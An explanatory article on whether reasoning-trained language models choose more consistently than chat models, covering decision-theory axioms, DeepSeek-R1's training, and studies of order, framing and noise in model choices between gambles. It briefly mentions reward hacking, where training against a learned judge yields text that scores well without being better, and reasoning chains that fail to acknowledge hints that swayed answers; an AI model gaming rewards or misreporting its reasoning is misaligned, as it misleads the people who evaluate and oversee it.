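# Do reasoning models make more consistent choices?

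## Reasoning-trained models and the rules of consistent choice

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their developers train them largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programs that must pass tests. Chat models, the older type, were trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they answer without a trained thinking phase. Reasoning models do much better at mathematics and programming, but that does not show that they make more consistent choices. The standards for judging consistency come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences and beliefs should fit together.

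Choices are consistent when they fit with one another. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa should not then pick cocoa over tea, and rewording the menu should not change their pick. None of these choices is a mistake on its own, because a choice between tea and coffee has no correct answer. This makes the effect of reasoning training hard to predict. Rewarding correct answers might not affect such choices, or it might instil habits of checking and comparing that carry over to them.

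### How a reasoning model is made and used

Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers then usually tune the network on example conversations. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a chat model, the score typically comes from a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer.

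OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to wide notice in 2024. In January 2025, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a detailed account of how they trained two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they skipped the example conversations and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network. They scored its replies by fixed rules. On mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and on coding problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to replies that put the reasoning between the right markers, but no rule scored the content of the reasoning.

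The model made sixteen attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the four correct attempts more likely and the text of the twelve wrong ones less likely. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also came to write longer replies without being told to, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives.

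R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and wrote poorly outside its specialities. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in stages. It tuned the model on a few thousand conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, tuned it again on reasoning and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. That last round ran for 1,700 steps and used rewards based on human-style preferences only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because longer training against a learned judge can lead to reward hacking, where the model produces text that scores well without being better. They concede that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* likewise reports that this kind of training suits problems with a verifiable answer better than it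 suits people's subjective preferences.

Each reward in R1's training recipe is given for one reply to one question. Consistency is a relation between replies to different questions, often in separate conversations, and no reward compares those replies. If R1 chooses more consistently than a chat model, that is a side effect of its training. DeepSeek encountered one such inconsistency when building its preference data. It used DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, to judge pairs of replies, and such judges can show position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. DeepSeek ran each judgment four times with the order shuffled and averaged the scores. This reduced the effect of order on the data but did not train a model to ignore order.

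A reasoning model writes thinking tokens before it writes its answer. The number of thinking tokens measures how long the model reasoned, and some services let the user request a maximum, called the token ceiling. On Anthropic's current Claude models, the amount of thinking adapts to each request, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, and the user controls it mainly through an effort setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets the user switch thinking off at high effort or below, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject such a request.

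### Transitivity and the money pump

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. Experiments on language models record choices, so it is safer to use the economists' definition, under which a model prefers A to B if it picks A when offered both.

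Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that prefers a kettle to a lamp, a radio to a kettle, and a lamp to a radio violates this rule, and a trader can exploit it. If the agent starts with the lamp, it will trade the lamp for the kettle and then the kettle for the radio. Because it strictly prefers the lamp to the radio, it will then hand over the radio plus, say, a dollar to get the lamp back. The agent now has what it started with, minus a dollar, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which decision theorists call a money pump.

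The argument assumes that an agent will trade whenever it likes the offered item at least as much as its own. On that assumption, each trade fits the agent's preferences, but the sequence leaves it worse off by its own standards. Not everyone accepts that cyclic preferences are irrational. Steele and Stefánsson describe a buyer comparing three cars. Speed stands out when the buyer compares the first with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why the three verdicts should form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that how good a fully described option is cannot depend on what it is compared with. A reasoning model could produce a cycle in the same way as the buyer if its chain of thought focuses on speed in one comparison and safety in the next, even if it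 gives a sensible explanation for each choice.

### Frame invariance and the disease problem

Frame invariance is the requirement that a choice stay the same when only the description of the outcomes changes. In the standard test, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Under program A, 200 people would be saved. Under program B, there was a one-in-three chance that all 600 would be saved and a two-in-three chance that nobody would. Seventy-two percent chose A and 28 percent chose B.

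Another 155 people read the same story with the programs described by how many people would die. Under program C, 400 people will die. Under program D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will. Of this group, 22 percent chose C and 78 percent chose D, even though C has the same outcome as A and D has the same odds as B. If the two groups were alike, at least half of all people would choose the sure program in one wording and the gamble in the other.

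Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They attributed it to people's tendency to avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. Rewording the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved therefore tends to shift people from avoiding risk to seeking it. Tversky and Kahneman compared preferences to the relative height of two mountains, which should not reverse when the viewer moves.

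Neither choice is wrong in itself. A consistent respondent may take the sure program both times or gamble both times. Because all four programs save 200 people on average, a respondent can use arithmetic to see that the wordings match, but not to choose between the sure program and the gamble.

### The independence axiom

The independence axiom is a rule about gambles: a preference between two of them does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. In symbols, write A ≾ B for "B is at least as good as A", and {pA, (1−p)C} for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Then

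if A ≾ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≾ {pB, (1−p)C}

for any C and any p between 0 and 1. The thought behind it is simple. With probability 1−p the agent ends up with C whatever it chose, so C gives no reason to favour either side, and only the part that differs should count.

People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and 78 percent took the sure money. Another group chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent took the $45 gamble. The second pair is just the first pair mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing, since a quarter of 80 percent is 20 percent. Whoever prefers the sure $30 in the first pair should prefer the chance of $30 in the second. (The economist Maurice Allais had devised the best-known choices of this type in 1953.)

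A third group faced a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Players who reached the second stage would get either $30 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $45, but had to choose between these options before the game began. The overall probabilities were the same as in the second pair, yet 74 percent chose the $30, much as in the first pair. Choices differed between two descriptions of the same gamble, which violates frame invariance. Tversky and Kahneman considered this the more fundamental of the two inconsistencies.

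### What follows from the axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how much these modest rules imply. They used transitivity and independence together with two further axioms. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options, which comes for free if preference just is choice and the experimenter insists on an answer. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The theorem, as Steele and Stefánsson present it, is that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always ranks gambles by expected utility:

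EU(gamble) = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Steele and Stefánsson use three holidays to show how to find them. Someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. An agent whose choices obey the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximizing something, even if it never does any calculation.

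The theorem does not specify the agent's tastes. It assumes frame invariance, because a gamble in the theorem consists only of prizes and probabilities, with no wording that could vary, and a gamble in several stages is treated as identical to its one-stage equivalent. An experimenter has to put every gamble into words, so they have to test frame invariance separately.

### Consistent, risk-neutral, unlike people

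Studies of language models tend to conflate three properties. An agent is consistent if it meets the requirements above. It is risk-neutral if it ranks gambles only by expected value, which is the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. It is unlike humans if it departs from the patterns that psychologists have found in people. An agent can have any of these properties without the others, except that a strictly risk-neutral agent that calculates correctly also ranks gambles consistently.

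In the earlier choice between a sure $30 and an 80 percent chance of $45, the gamble has an expected value of $36, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A cautious agent might instead value money at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. For this agent, the sure $30 has a utility of 5.48 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6.71, or 5.37. It takes the $30 and gives up $6 on average. Adding a 75 percent chance of nothing to both options lowers the expected utilities to 1.37 and 1.34, so the agent still chooses the $30 option. Its choices break no axiom, so it would be wrong to count its preference for the lower expected value as an error.

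Reasoning models are good at arithmetic, and a model that multiplies payoffs by probabilities and picks the larger product will pass nearly any consistency test built from money gambles, whether or not it has stable preferences about anything else. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four axioms with thinking on and off. They found that thinking raised compliance and also moved choices toward expected value. The move toward expected value may well explain much of the rise in compliance. Distinguishing stable preferences from expected-value calculation requires choices that expected value doesn't settle, such as the disease problem, or choices between goods that have no numbers attached.

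Another form of caution does break the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a rational agent may give a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would warrant. Such an agent can make choices like Allais's without any error in reasoning. The most widely discussed objection is that the agent will be inconsistent over time, making a plan and then no longer wanting to carry it out. Critics add that the agent may turn down free information. Because the dispute is unsettled, a violation of independence is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a choice that changes with the wording.

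How closely a model's choices resemble people's is a poor guide to how consistent they are. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was meant for an idealized decision maker, not as a description of real ones. A model that departs from human answers may therefore be more consistent than people are. But a model that gambled when the disease problem was framed as lives saved, and played safe when it was framed as deaths, would reverse the human majority's pattern and violate frame invariance just as badly. A test that checks only for the human bias would miss this. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, guards against this by scoring the size of a shift separately from its direction.

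### The dual-process prediction

The main reason to expect reasoning to help comes from psychology. Dual-process theories divide human thought into a fast, associative kind and a slow, deliberate kind. They attribute framing effects and similar biases to fast thinking and hold that deliberation can override them. A chat model's immediate answer is somewhat like a snap judgment, and a reasoning model's thinking phase is somewhat like deliberation. Kraishan uses this analogy to form a testable hypothesis that, if the analogy holds, bias should shrink as deliberation grows. A reasoning model should then be less biased than a comparable chat model, and it should become less biased as it uses more thinking tokens.

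There are reasons to doubt this prediction even before seeing any results. It assumes that inconsistency comes from haste and that more thought would produce a better answer. That fits the disease problem, where a moment's thought shows that the two wordings are equivalent. It fits less well where a model has no settled ranking of the options, because longer reasoning then has no ranking to recover and may build a new case each time. The written chain of thought may also be a poor record of what produced the answer. Kraishan cites work in which hints influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models acknowledged those hints only a minority of the time.

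If inconsistency falls with more thinking only in choices between money gambles, the dual-process account can explain the result, but so can better arithmetic.

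## How studies isolate the effect of reasoning

A reasoning model is trained differently from a chat model and thinks before it answers, and either difference could make its choices more consistent. Training might make the model rank options more consistently even when it answers immediately, or all the improvement might come from the thinking. The distinction matters to users because they can often switch thinking on or off but cannot retrain the model.

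### Four comparisons

The easiest method is to compare a reasoning model with a chat model from the same company. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested such pairs on choices between gambles, including GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's chat model. The models in each pair have different weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and reasoning training is only one possible reason for the difference. GPT-5.1 also belongs to a later generation than GPT-4.1. The DeepSeek models are more closely matched because both started from the same pretrained network, but their later training differed in many ways. If the reasoning model in a pair chooses more consistently, the cause could be its training, its thinking, newer data or a larger network. Studies also classify models differently. Ge and colleagues class Claude Haiku 4.5 as a conversational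 model, while Kraishan ran it as a reasoning model with thinking on.

Running the same weights with thinking on and off removes the differences in size, data and generation. Kraishan did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) did it with three sizes of GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.6 and with two open-weight models. The model has had the same training in both conditions, so any difference must arise when it answers. This comparison can therefore show that thinking matters, but not whether training does.

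However, switching thinking on or off often changes other things too. Ajayi and colleagues told the models to respond with only "A" or "B" when thinking was off, and to take their time and reason through the question when it was on, so part of any effect may come from the instruction. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", warns that a thinking switch can also alter the template or system prompt around the question. A model trained to think may also be unusually bad at answering without thinking, in which case the gap between on and off would exaggerate its advantage over an ordinary chat model. Some models have no working switch. When Kraishan requested zero thinking from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model, both still averaged more than 1,000 thinking tokens.

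Researchers can also leave thinking on and compare low effort with high effort. This too holds the weights fixed, so it tests only the effect of thinking at the time of the answer, but it can show whether that effect grows with more thinking. However, changing the effort setting can also change the system prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* avoids this by cutting off Qwen3's thinking after a set number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048, and adding the phrase Qwen3 itself uses to stop, so that only the amount of thinking changes. But the model must then answer from unfinished reasoning, which may differ from reasoning it would have kept short anyway.

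The last comparison uses checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at successive stages of one training run. Ge and colleagues used checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Its reasoning version goes through fine-tuning on examples, then training on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Because pretraining and network size stay the same, a change from one checkpoint to the next must come from the training in between. Checkpoints are therefore the best evidence that training matters, and they can also help locate the stage responsible, which Ge and colleagues suspect is the fine-tuning. However, the small chat version of Olmo 3 is a flawed control because its developers started it from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, which had already had some reasoning training.

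A later checkpoint may also think longer than an earlier one, so training could affect consistency entirely through the extra thinking. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to run each checkpoint with thinking on and with it off. If an early checkpoint produced cycles in 20 percent of triples with thinking off, and a later one produced them in 12 percent with thinking off and 5 percent with thinking on, training alone would account for a drop of 8 percentage points and thinking for a further 7.

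### Why a token ceiling is not a dose

Testing whether more thinking helps requires knowing how much thinking took place. A token ceiling is like the size of a glass, which limits how much someone can drink without settling how much they do drink. Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded the average number of thinking tokens each model used:

| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
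|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its ceiling, but it rarely came near the higher ones. Raising the ceiling eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, increased its thinking by only 42 percent. GPT-5.1 accepts an effort level instead of a ceiling, so the service that relayed Kraishan's requests converted each ceiling into a level, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens every time. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79 percent of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52 percent of Qwen3's exceeded it.

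GPT-5.1 did no extra thinking when its ceiling rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so its flat inconsistency over that range doesn't show that more thinking makes no difference. Kraishan instead related each model's bias to the tokens it used, on a scale where each step is roughly a doubling, and found no reliable decline. GPT-5.1's averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0 to 225 tokens, so its results compare no thinking with a little. No model's average exceeded about 3,400 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what tens of thousands would do.

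Comparing responses by the number of tokens used can mislead, because the researcher does not set that number. A model may use the most tokens on the questions that are hardest for it, and it may also be least consistent on those questions. Longer reasoning could then be associated with inconsistency across questions even if reasoning improves consistency. Kraishan reduces this problem by estimating the trend within each question.

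Other studies have found controls on reasoning length just as loose. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang argue that researchers should first check whether the setting changed how much the model reasoned, since a finding of "no effect of effort" is uninformative if the effort did not change. Asking for a token limit in the prompt works no better. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens when the prompt asked for at most 256, and 735 when it asked for at most 1,024.

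A larger thinking budget may barely increase reasoning in newer models, too. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with a budget of 32,000 and 387 with a budget of 4,000. The study therefore treats its Opus 5 settings as repeated samples of one model, not as different amounts of reasoning.

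### How decisiveness can pass for consistency

Decisiveness is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A more decisive model produces fewer cycles even if its ranking is no better, so decisiveness is easy to mistake for consistency.

Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but its answers are noisy. On each of the three pairs it picks the better item with probability p, independently of its other answers. Two combinations of answers form a cycle:

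A over B, B over C, C over A: p × p × (1 − p)

B over A, C over B, A over C: (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p

Adding these gives p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)]. The bracket equals 1, so the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p).

If the model picks the better item 60 percent of the time, the two terms are 0.144 and 0.096, so it forms a cycle 24 percent of the time. A model with no ranking that flipped a coin on every pair would form one 25 percent of the time. If the model with a ranking picks the better item 95 percent of the time, the chance of a cycle is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent. That is about a fifth of the rate at 60 percent, although the ranking is the same.

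This drop has some practical value, since someone who asks each question once will see fewer contradictions. But it isn't evidence of a more orderly ranking, because reasoning training could cause it just by making answers more repeatable. Comparisons of weaker and stronger models have the same problem. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, but these may not be separate findings, because stronger preferences automatically reduce cycles.

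A model can also be decisive without being consistent, and Ge and colleagues measure the two separately. Their decisiveness score is the share of answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over questions. Their order-consistency score is 1 minus the average change in an option's share when the two options swap places. A model that always picks the first option scores 1 for decisiveness and 0 for order consistency. A model that chooses by coin flip scores 0.5 for decisiveness but, given enough samples, 1 for order consistency, because swapping the options doesn't change how often it picks each one.

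With few samples, noise also lowers the consistency score. Ge and colleagues asked a model each question ten times per condition. If a model picked between two options at random, with equal odds, the share of times it chose a given option would differ between the two orders by about 0.18 on average over ten trials in each order. Its order-consistency score would then be near 0.82 instead of 1. A noisy chat model can therefore look sensitive to order when it is not. Ge and colleagues report that raising the number of samples to 50 changed little, so chance probably does not explain the large gaps they found.

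### Separating noise from preference

The most direct remedy is to ask each question many times and compare the majority answers. If a model picks the better item 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 answers on each pair will favour the better item about 98 percent of the time, and the rate of cycles will fall from 24 percent to about 2 percent. But a model that leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A will keep its cycle however many answers the researcher collects.

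Repeating a question helps measure noise only if the answers can vary. Ajayi and colleagues asked the models each question ten times in each of two option orders, but at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Repeats then tend to return the same answer, so the twenty trials reveal much less about noise than twenty independent samples would.

Researchers can use choice probabilities to set a standard for how firmly a model's choices must follow a ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Their looser test requires a single ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair, and their stricter test raises this to 0.9. A model that follows its ranking 60 percent of the time on every pair passes only the looser test,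 while one that follows it 95 percent of the time passes both. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the looser test on nine of twelve sets of questions and the stricter test on none, so it usually had a ranking but followed it weakly.

Wasson and colleagues measured each model's choice probability in a single query, using the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer. But the first token comes before any thinking, so they had to run all five models with thinking off. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise restricted models to a one-token answer when choosing between investments, and they compare such answers to fast, intuitive human judgment. The cleanest way to measure noise therefore can't be used when a model reasons before answering. Such a model may write a different chain of thought each time, so a researcher has to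 sample many of them to see how much its choices vary.

Fitted choice models offer another way to separate noise from preference. They assume that a model assigns each option a value and then chooses with some randomness. Ge and colleagues use the form

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures decisiveness. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and at high β the model almost always picks the higher-valued option. Other parameters describe tastes, such as how steeply value rises with money and how heavily small probabilities count. When Ge and colleagues fitted these parameters to choices between gambles with stated odds, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's chat model had nearly identical tastes, but R1's β was much higher, at 832 versus 181 for gains and 711 versus 149 for losses. This suggests that the reasoning model mostly applied the same preferences more consistently.

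The formula has no term for an option's position, so if a chat model favours whichever gamble comes first, the fit treats this as noise and returns a low β. Wang and colleagues include a position term, which lets them estimate the strength of a preference after removing the effect of position. For games played over several rounds, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, add terms for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional lapses. They argue that without such terms, a researcher may mistake a planning error for a preference.

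Noise does not account for every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found patterns in seven open-weight models that random error around a single ranking could not explain.

### Option order, familiar questions and answer formats

Because position bias is common, most of these studies counterbalance, presenting each pair in both orders or randomizing the order. The method affects how consistent a model appears, as with a model that always picks the first option. If the researcher always lists items alphabetically, the model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks like a perfect ranking. If the researcher randomizes the order and asks each question once, every answer is in effect a coin flip and a quarter of triples form cycles. If the researcher asks in both orders and averages the answers, every pair comes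 out at 50–50 and the model looks indifferent.

Averaging can also hide a problem that researchers ought to report. Wasson and colleagues compared each model's answers in the two orders at six levels of severity. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or the places where its ranking broke down. After averaging across both orders and all levels of severity, however, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and for three of those four it matched none of the rankings found in the separate sets. Counterbalancing therefore works best when researchers examine the two orders separately before combining them. Chawla and colleagues also varied the wording of the question and gave the options random labels, since a model may favour a letter as well as a position.

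Another difficulty is that many textbooks include famous test questions, such as the disease problem and Allais's gambles, along with the usual human answers and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent. A model that has learned this material could repeat the human answer and look biased, or apply the textbook's correction and look consistent. Neither response would reveal much about how it chooses elsewhere. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, such as an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000 against a sure loss of $3,500. The new numbers prevent a model from simply recalling an answer, but it may still recognize the type of problem.

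Writing new questions has its own drawbacks. Ajayi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write graded versions of the outcomes in their study, and it was also one of the models they tested. They had people review the material and used GPT-5.5 to check the grading. These checks guard against badly ordered versions, but not against any advantage Opus 4.6 might have with its own text.

The answer format can also bias a comparison. When a prompt tells both models to reply with a single letter, the chat model can't write out its calculations, while the reasoning model can still work through the problem in its thinking tokens. The reasoning model's advantage might then come from having space to write, and a chat model asked to reason before choosing might match it. Ge and colleagues asked for a brief mathematical explanation in one condition, but they did not test whether it matters if the explanation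 comes before or after the choice.

Length limits can cut off a reasoning model's long deliberations before it gives an answer. Ge and colleagues capped each output at 1,024 tokens and calculated choice rates from valid answers only. If thinking counted towards that cap, their results would describe only the model's shorter deliberations. Kraishan ran into this problem in a pilot and set aside extra tokens for the answer. Some answers were still unusable because the Qwen3 chat model gave a raw quantity instead of an option number in 7.2 percent of its responses, mostly on questions that asked for an estimate.

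### Which generations of models the evidence covers

The choice experiments tested reasoning models released between January 2025 and June 2026, so their findings may not hold for later models. Kraishan, and Ge and colleagues, tested models ranging from DeepSeek-R1, the January 2025 release, to GPT-5.1. The newest models tested by Ajayi and colleagues were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest tested by Wang and colleagues was GPT-5.4. Chawla and colleagues included Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. The robotics study used later models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, but it measured how well they programmed robots, not how consistently they made choices.

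## Order, gains and losses in choices between gambles

Ge and colleagues asked 20 language models and 360 people in the United States to choose between money gambles, and varied how they presented each choice. Reasoning models were more consistent than chat models on almost every measure. Their choices changed little when the options swapped places, which is good evidence of consistency. They also scored high on the test of how they handle gains and losses, but this is much weaker evidence because a perfectly consistent but cautious agent can score zero on that test.

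### Three pairs of gambles

The experiment used three pairs of gambles. Each pair had one version in which the amounts were winnings and one in which they were losses. If the stated outcome did not occur, the respondent neither won nor lost anything.

| Option A | Option B | Average amount, A and B | Better average when winning | Better average when losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
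| 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

The last two columns show what an agent guided only by expected value would choose. Its choice flips in every pair, because it picks the gamble with the larger average amount when the amounts are gains and the smaller when they are losses.

Some questions stated the odds. Others showed each option as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes drawn at random from the same odds. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of $100 might appear as fifteen payouts of $100 and five of nothing. Each question came with the options in both orders and with three different instructions about explaining the answer. Asking for an explanation also shifted choices, especially in chat models.

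Each model answered 324 questions ten times each at temperature 1, which leaves the usual randomness in its output. Only 36 of the questions stated the odds. The other 288 gave histories of outcomes instead, so a plain average over all the questions mostly reflects how models choose from those histories.

### Two clusters of models

Ge and colleagues compared two models by calculating how often each chose a particular option on each question, then correlating the two sets of rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated. The comparison also included the 360 people, treated as a single population, and an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value.

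The leading commercial models split into two clusters. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) formed one, and the chat models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) formed the other. Correlations were above 0.8 within a cluster and typically 0.6 or lower between clusters. The correlation with the choices of an expected-value maximizer was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models, below 0.5 for the chat models and 0.14 for people.

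The human figure is probably so low because people tend to depart from expected value on pairs like these three. No model closely matched people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came nearest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were less like people than the chat models were.

The split between reasoning and chat models persisted when Ge and colleagues tried three opening phrases for the prompt on four models of each kind. The reasoning models' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with one another and 0.31 with the chat models' choices. The split also persisted in 1,000 rounds of simulated resampling, which checked whether chance variation in the answers could have produced it. The resampling used the same three pairs of gambles, so it suggests that these models would divide again on these questions but can't show that they would divide on others.

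A high correlation with the expected-value maximizer is also a poor measure of how firmly a model chooses. Given enough samples, a model that picked the higher-value option 60 percent of the time on every question would correlate perfectly with an agent that picked it every time. The fitted decisiveness parameter, β, measures this difference. The table gives β for gains and losses, first with stated odds and then with histories. The fit allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000.

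| | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Histories, gains | Histories, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
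| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the values of two options differ by 0.01 on the fitted scale. The formula predicts that DeepSeek-R1, with a β of 832, will pick the better option more than 99.9 percent of the time. The prediction is 86 percent for the DeepSeek chat model, with a β of 181, and 57 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a β of 27. GPT-4.1 has a β of 0.01 for stated losses, so it appears to choose between them at random.

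The large gaps in this table are more informative than the exact numbers. The same fits also estimate each model's risk preference, but three pairs of gambles provide very little information about it. For GPT-5.1, the main estimate of the risk parameter is 0.87, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean caution with gains, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which would make the model risk-seeking. With the probability weights fitted alongside them, both the cautious and the risk-seeking settings favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. Exact neutrality does too, so the data can't distinguish between them. The similar risk preferences estimated for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's chat model are therefore weak evidence that the two models share the same preferences.

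### Swapping the options

Suppose a model chooses the 80 percent chance of 5,000 in nine out of ten answers when that gamble comes first, and in four out of ten when it comes second. The share changes by 0.5, so the model's order consistency on this question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ge and colleagues found that order barely affected the reasoning models but strongly influenced the chat models.

The result on order is the most convincing in the study because it doesn't depend on the model's attitude to risk. Whether an agent is cautious, bold or risk-neutral, it should ignore which gamble comes first. The human participants scored much closer to the reasoning models than to the chat models. But the human score pools many people's choices, so switches in opposite directions could cancel out.

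Arithmetic may still explain part of the reasoning models' advantage. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models, all answering without thinking, a choice between two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. Most models strongly favoured one label, usually the first. When the portfolios clearly differed, position no longer decided the choice. Position bias seems to act as a tie-breaker, and the options in the first of Ge and colleagues' pairs are nearly tied, with averages of 33 and 32.64. A model that doesn't multiply could easily treat them as equal and take whichever comes first, while one that does multiply finds that the same option has the higher average in either order.

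If so, the advantage might shrink when a quick calculation can't show which option is better. Results from other tasks are mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on questions about a set of documents. The models' performance varied less with a document's position when they used reasoning. But unlike choices that depend on preference, those questions have correct answers that a model can look up.

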